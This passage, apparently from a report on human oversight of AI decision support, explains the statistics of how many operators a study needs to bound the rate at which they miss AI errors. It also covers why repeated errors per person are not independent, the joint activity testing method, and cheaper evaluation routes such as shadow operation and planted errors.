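For 24 operators, $0.05^{1/24}$ is 0.883, so the miss rate could still be as high as 11.7%. The last column applies these limits to a system that makes 200 errors a year.

| Operators, with no misses | Highest miss rate still possible | Uncaught errors per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 23 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 10 |
| 299 | 0.997% | 2 |

Many studies of professionals are too small to show that a miss rate meets the stricter limits. Even if all 38 physicians in the intensive-care simulator had each faced one surprise error and caught it, the true miss rate could have been as high as 7.6%.

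Planners should also allow for a miss when setting the sample size. If one operator misses the error, showing a miss rate below 5% takes 93 operators instead of 59. Even if operators truly miss only 2% of errors, the chance that all 59 catch the error is $0.98^{59}$, or about 30%. A study planned for exactly 59 operators would therefore fail to show a miss rate below 5% about 70% of the time.

Comparing two deadlines takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, researchers need about 60 operators at each deadline, and to detect a fall to 80% they need about 200. Few organisations could run a study that large after every model update.

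Researchers can also time the same 59 people as they check an output. If each person completes one check, researchers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of operators would take no longer than the slowest person in the study. The surprise error has to come before the timed check, because asking people to check an output would warn them that it might be wrong.

Researchers need many more cases, but not more operators, to measure how often operators reject correct advice. If an AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, then under the joint-error formula an operator who catches 90% of its errors can reject at most 0.09% of its correct advice. To show that operators stay below this limit, researchers need about 3,300 correct recommendations with none rejected, or about 56 for each of 59 operators. Even this sample is too small if a few sceptical operators account for most rejections.

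All these figures are valid only if the participants resemble the people who will use the system. Volunteers may be more skilled or more interested in AI than their colleagues. The result also covers only the errors tested. If every participant catches a heading that points the wrong way, that is little evidence that they would catch one that leaves slightly too small a gap.

### Why repeated failures are not independent surprises

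Giving each of 24 operators ten wrong outputs would be much cheaper. If they caught all 240, the formula would seem to show a miss rate below about 1.2%. But the formula requires independent results, and ten results from the same operator are not independent.

An operator who has just caught a wrong output expects another and checks more carefully. In the driving studies, people took over faster when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Responses to the second to tenth errors therefore mostly show how people perform when they are expecting an error, whereas an operator at work may go months without seeing a serious one.

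Results from the same person also tend to resemble each other. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one operator in ten never checks the AI and everyone else always does. The chance that a group of 24 includes none of the operators who never check is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. Testing each person on ten errors instead of one does not change that chance or provide more information about how many such operators there are.

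Real operators are less extreme, and statisticians can adjust for the similarity. If each person faces $k$ errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person, the effective number of results is:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{total results}}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If 240 results include ten from each person, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 65 independent results (240/3.7). This adjustment doesn't correct for the loss of surprise when people are tested repeatedly, and researchers can't estimate the correlation if everyone catches everything.

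Repeated errors are still useful for comparing two displays or training people to recognise bad advice. Researchers who use them need to report results for the first error separately and keep participants from telling each other about it. A controller who hears at lunch that the system gave a wrong heading will be looking for one in the afternoon session.

### Joint activity testing

An average catch rate can hide a group of cases in which people and AI fail together. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes a method for finding such cases by measuring how well people and technology perform together as the task gets harder. Researchers collect cases that range from easy to hard, including some where the AI does well and some where it does badly. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the researchers plot joint performance against difficulty. A steep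 drop shows where the combination is brittle.

This invented example shows why the range matters:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Moderate | 15% | 85% | 92% |
| Hard | 5% | 70% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 92% | 94% |

The AI raises average accuracy by 2 percentage points, but accuracy on hard cases falls from 70% to 40%. If those are the cases in which patients die or aircraft collide, the system could make the service more dangerous.

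Researchers have to decide what counts as a "hard" case, because the cases that are difficult for people differ from those that are difficult for AI. In the nursing experiment by Morey and colleagues, misleading AI predictions made people fail on cases they handled easily alone. A test that included only cases difficult for nurses could have missed this effect.

Morey, Rayo and David Woods also argue in AI Frontiers that developers shouldn't rely on patching each failure a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and patches can introduce new ones. They recommend that evaluations focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected errors. This is a good reason to test recovery, though it is still worth fixing known faults where possible.

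The most ambitious claim made for the method is that its results allow predictions about cases outside the test. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method for commercial use, says the method can identify brittleness in rare but critical situations. If performance falls steadily as patients become more complicated, a further fall with even more complicated patients is a reasonable expectation. But that trend can't predict what happens when a sensor fails or an update introduces a new kind of error, because such failures may be unrelated to how complicated the patient is.

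Joint activity testing also needs expertise and planning, and its developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. They are working on software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. Because participants see several misleading outputs in one session, the method is better at finding where performance collapses than at estimating how often operators will miss a rare error.

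### Cheaper routes and their weaknesses

In shadow operation, the AI runs on live data while operators work without seeing its output. Researchers can measure how often the AI is wrong in real conditions and whether its advice would have arrived in time. The Copenhagen dispatch trial did something similar for the calls in which alerts were hidden. Shadow operation can't show how often operators would catch the AI's errors, because they never see its advice. The AI's accuracy may also be hard to judge. For example, if a controller turns an aircraft left, nobody finds out for certain whether the AI's proposed right turn would have worked.

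Once operators can see the advice, their organisation can record how they respond to it. Warner and colleagues suggest that hospitals use their existing AI tools to record response times and how often clinicians override the output. This could start quickly and cover thousands of cases, but an override may mean that the clinician caught an error, noticed something the model couldn't detect, or wrongly rejected good advice. Structured interviews can help distinguish these explanations by reconstructing what the clinician saw and thought, although people may remember their reasoning as clearer than it was.

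A manager could measure how often operators catch wrong recommendations by planting some in training sessions, or even in live work if the software withdraws them before anyone can act on them. Tests spread over a year could show whether that rate changes, without bringing hundreds of people into a simulator. However, live tests take up operators' attention, and if the software fails to withdraw an error, the test could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Operators may also learn to recognise planted errors and miss real ones.

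People who know that software is recording their mistakes may behave differently. At the National Academies' workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical students who were so afraid of making mistakes in front of an AI training system that they performed unnaturally. Operators who think they could lose their jobs over a missed test case might check everything or avoid using the AI. Keeping the results separate from staff appraisals would probably help but wouldn't remove the effect entirely.

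Organisations can also pool data. Three control centres with 20 operators each could reach the 59 needed to show a miss rate below 5%, if all the sessions use the same system version, deadline and kind of error. Academic experiments are harder to combine. A review summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that each laboratory had built its own testbed, so there was none that researchers generally agreed on.

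The Academies' committee recommends an incident repository for every AI system, where users and supervisors record unexpected behaviour. Practitioners could use these reports to choose realistic errors for simulator studies. They couldn't use the reports to calculate the share of errors that operators catch, because ten reports of corrected advice could mean operators caught ten errors out of ten or ten out of a hundred.
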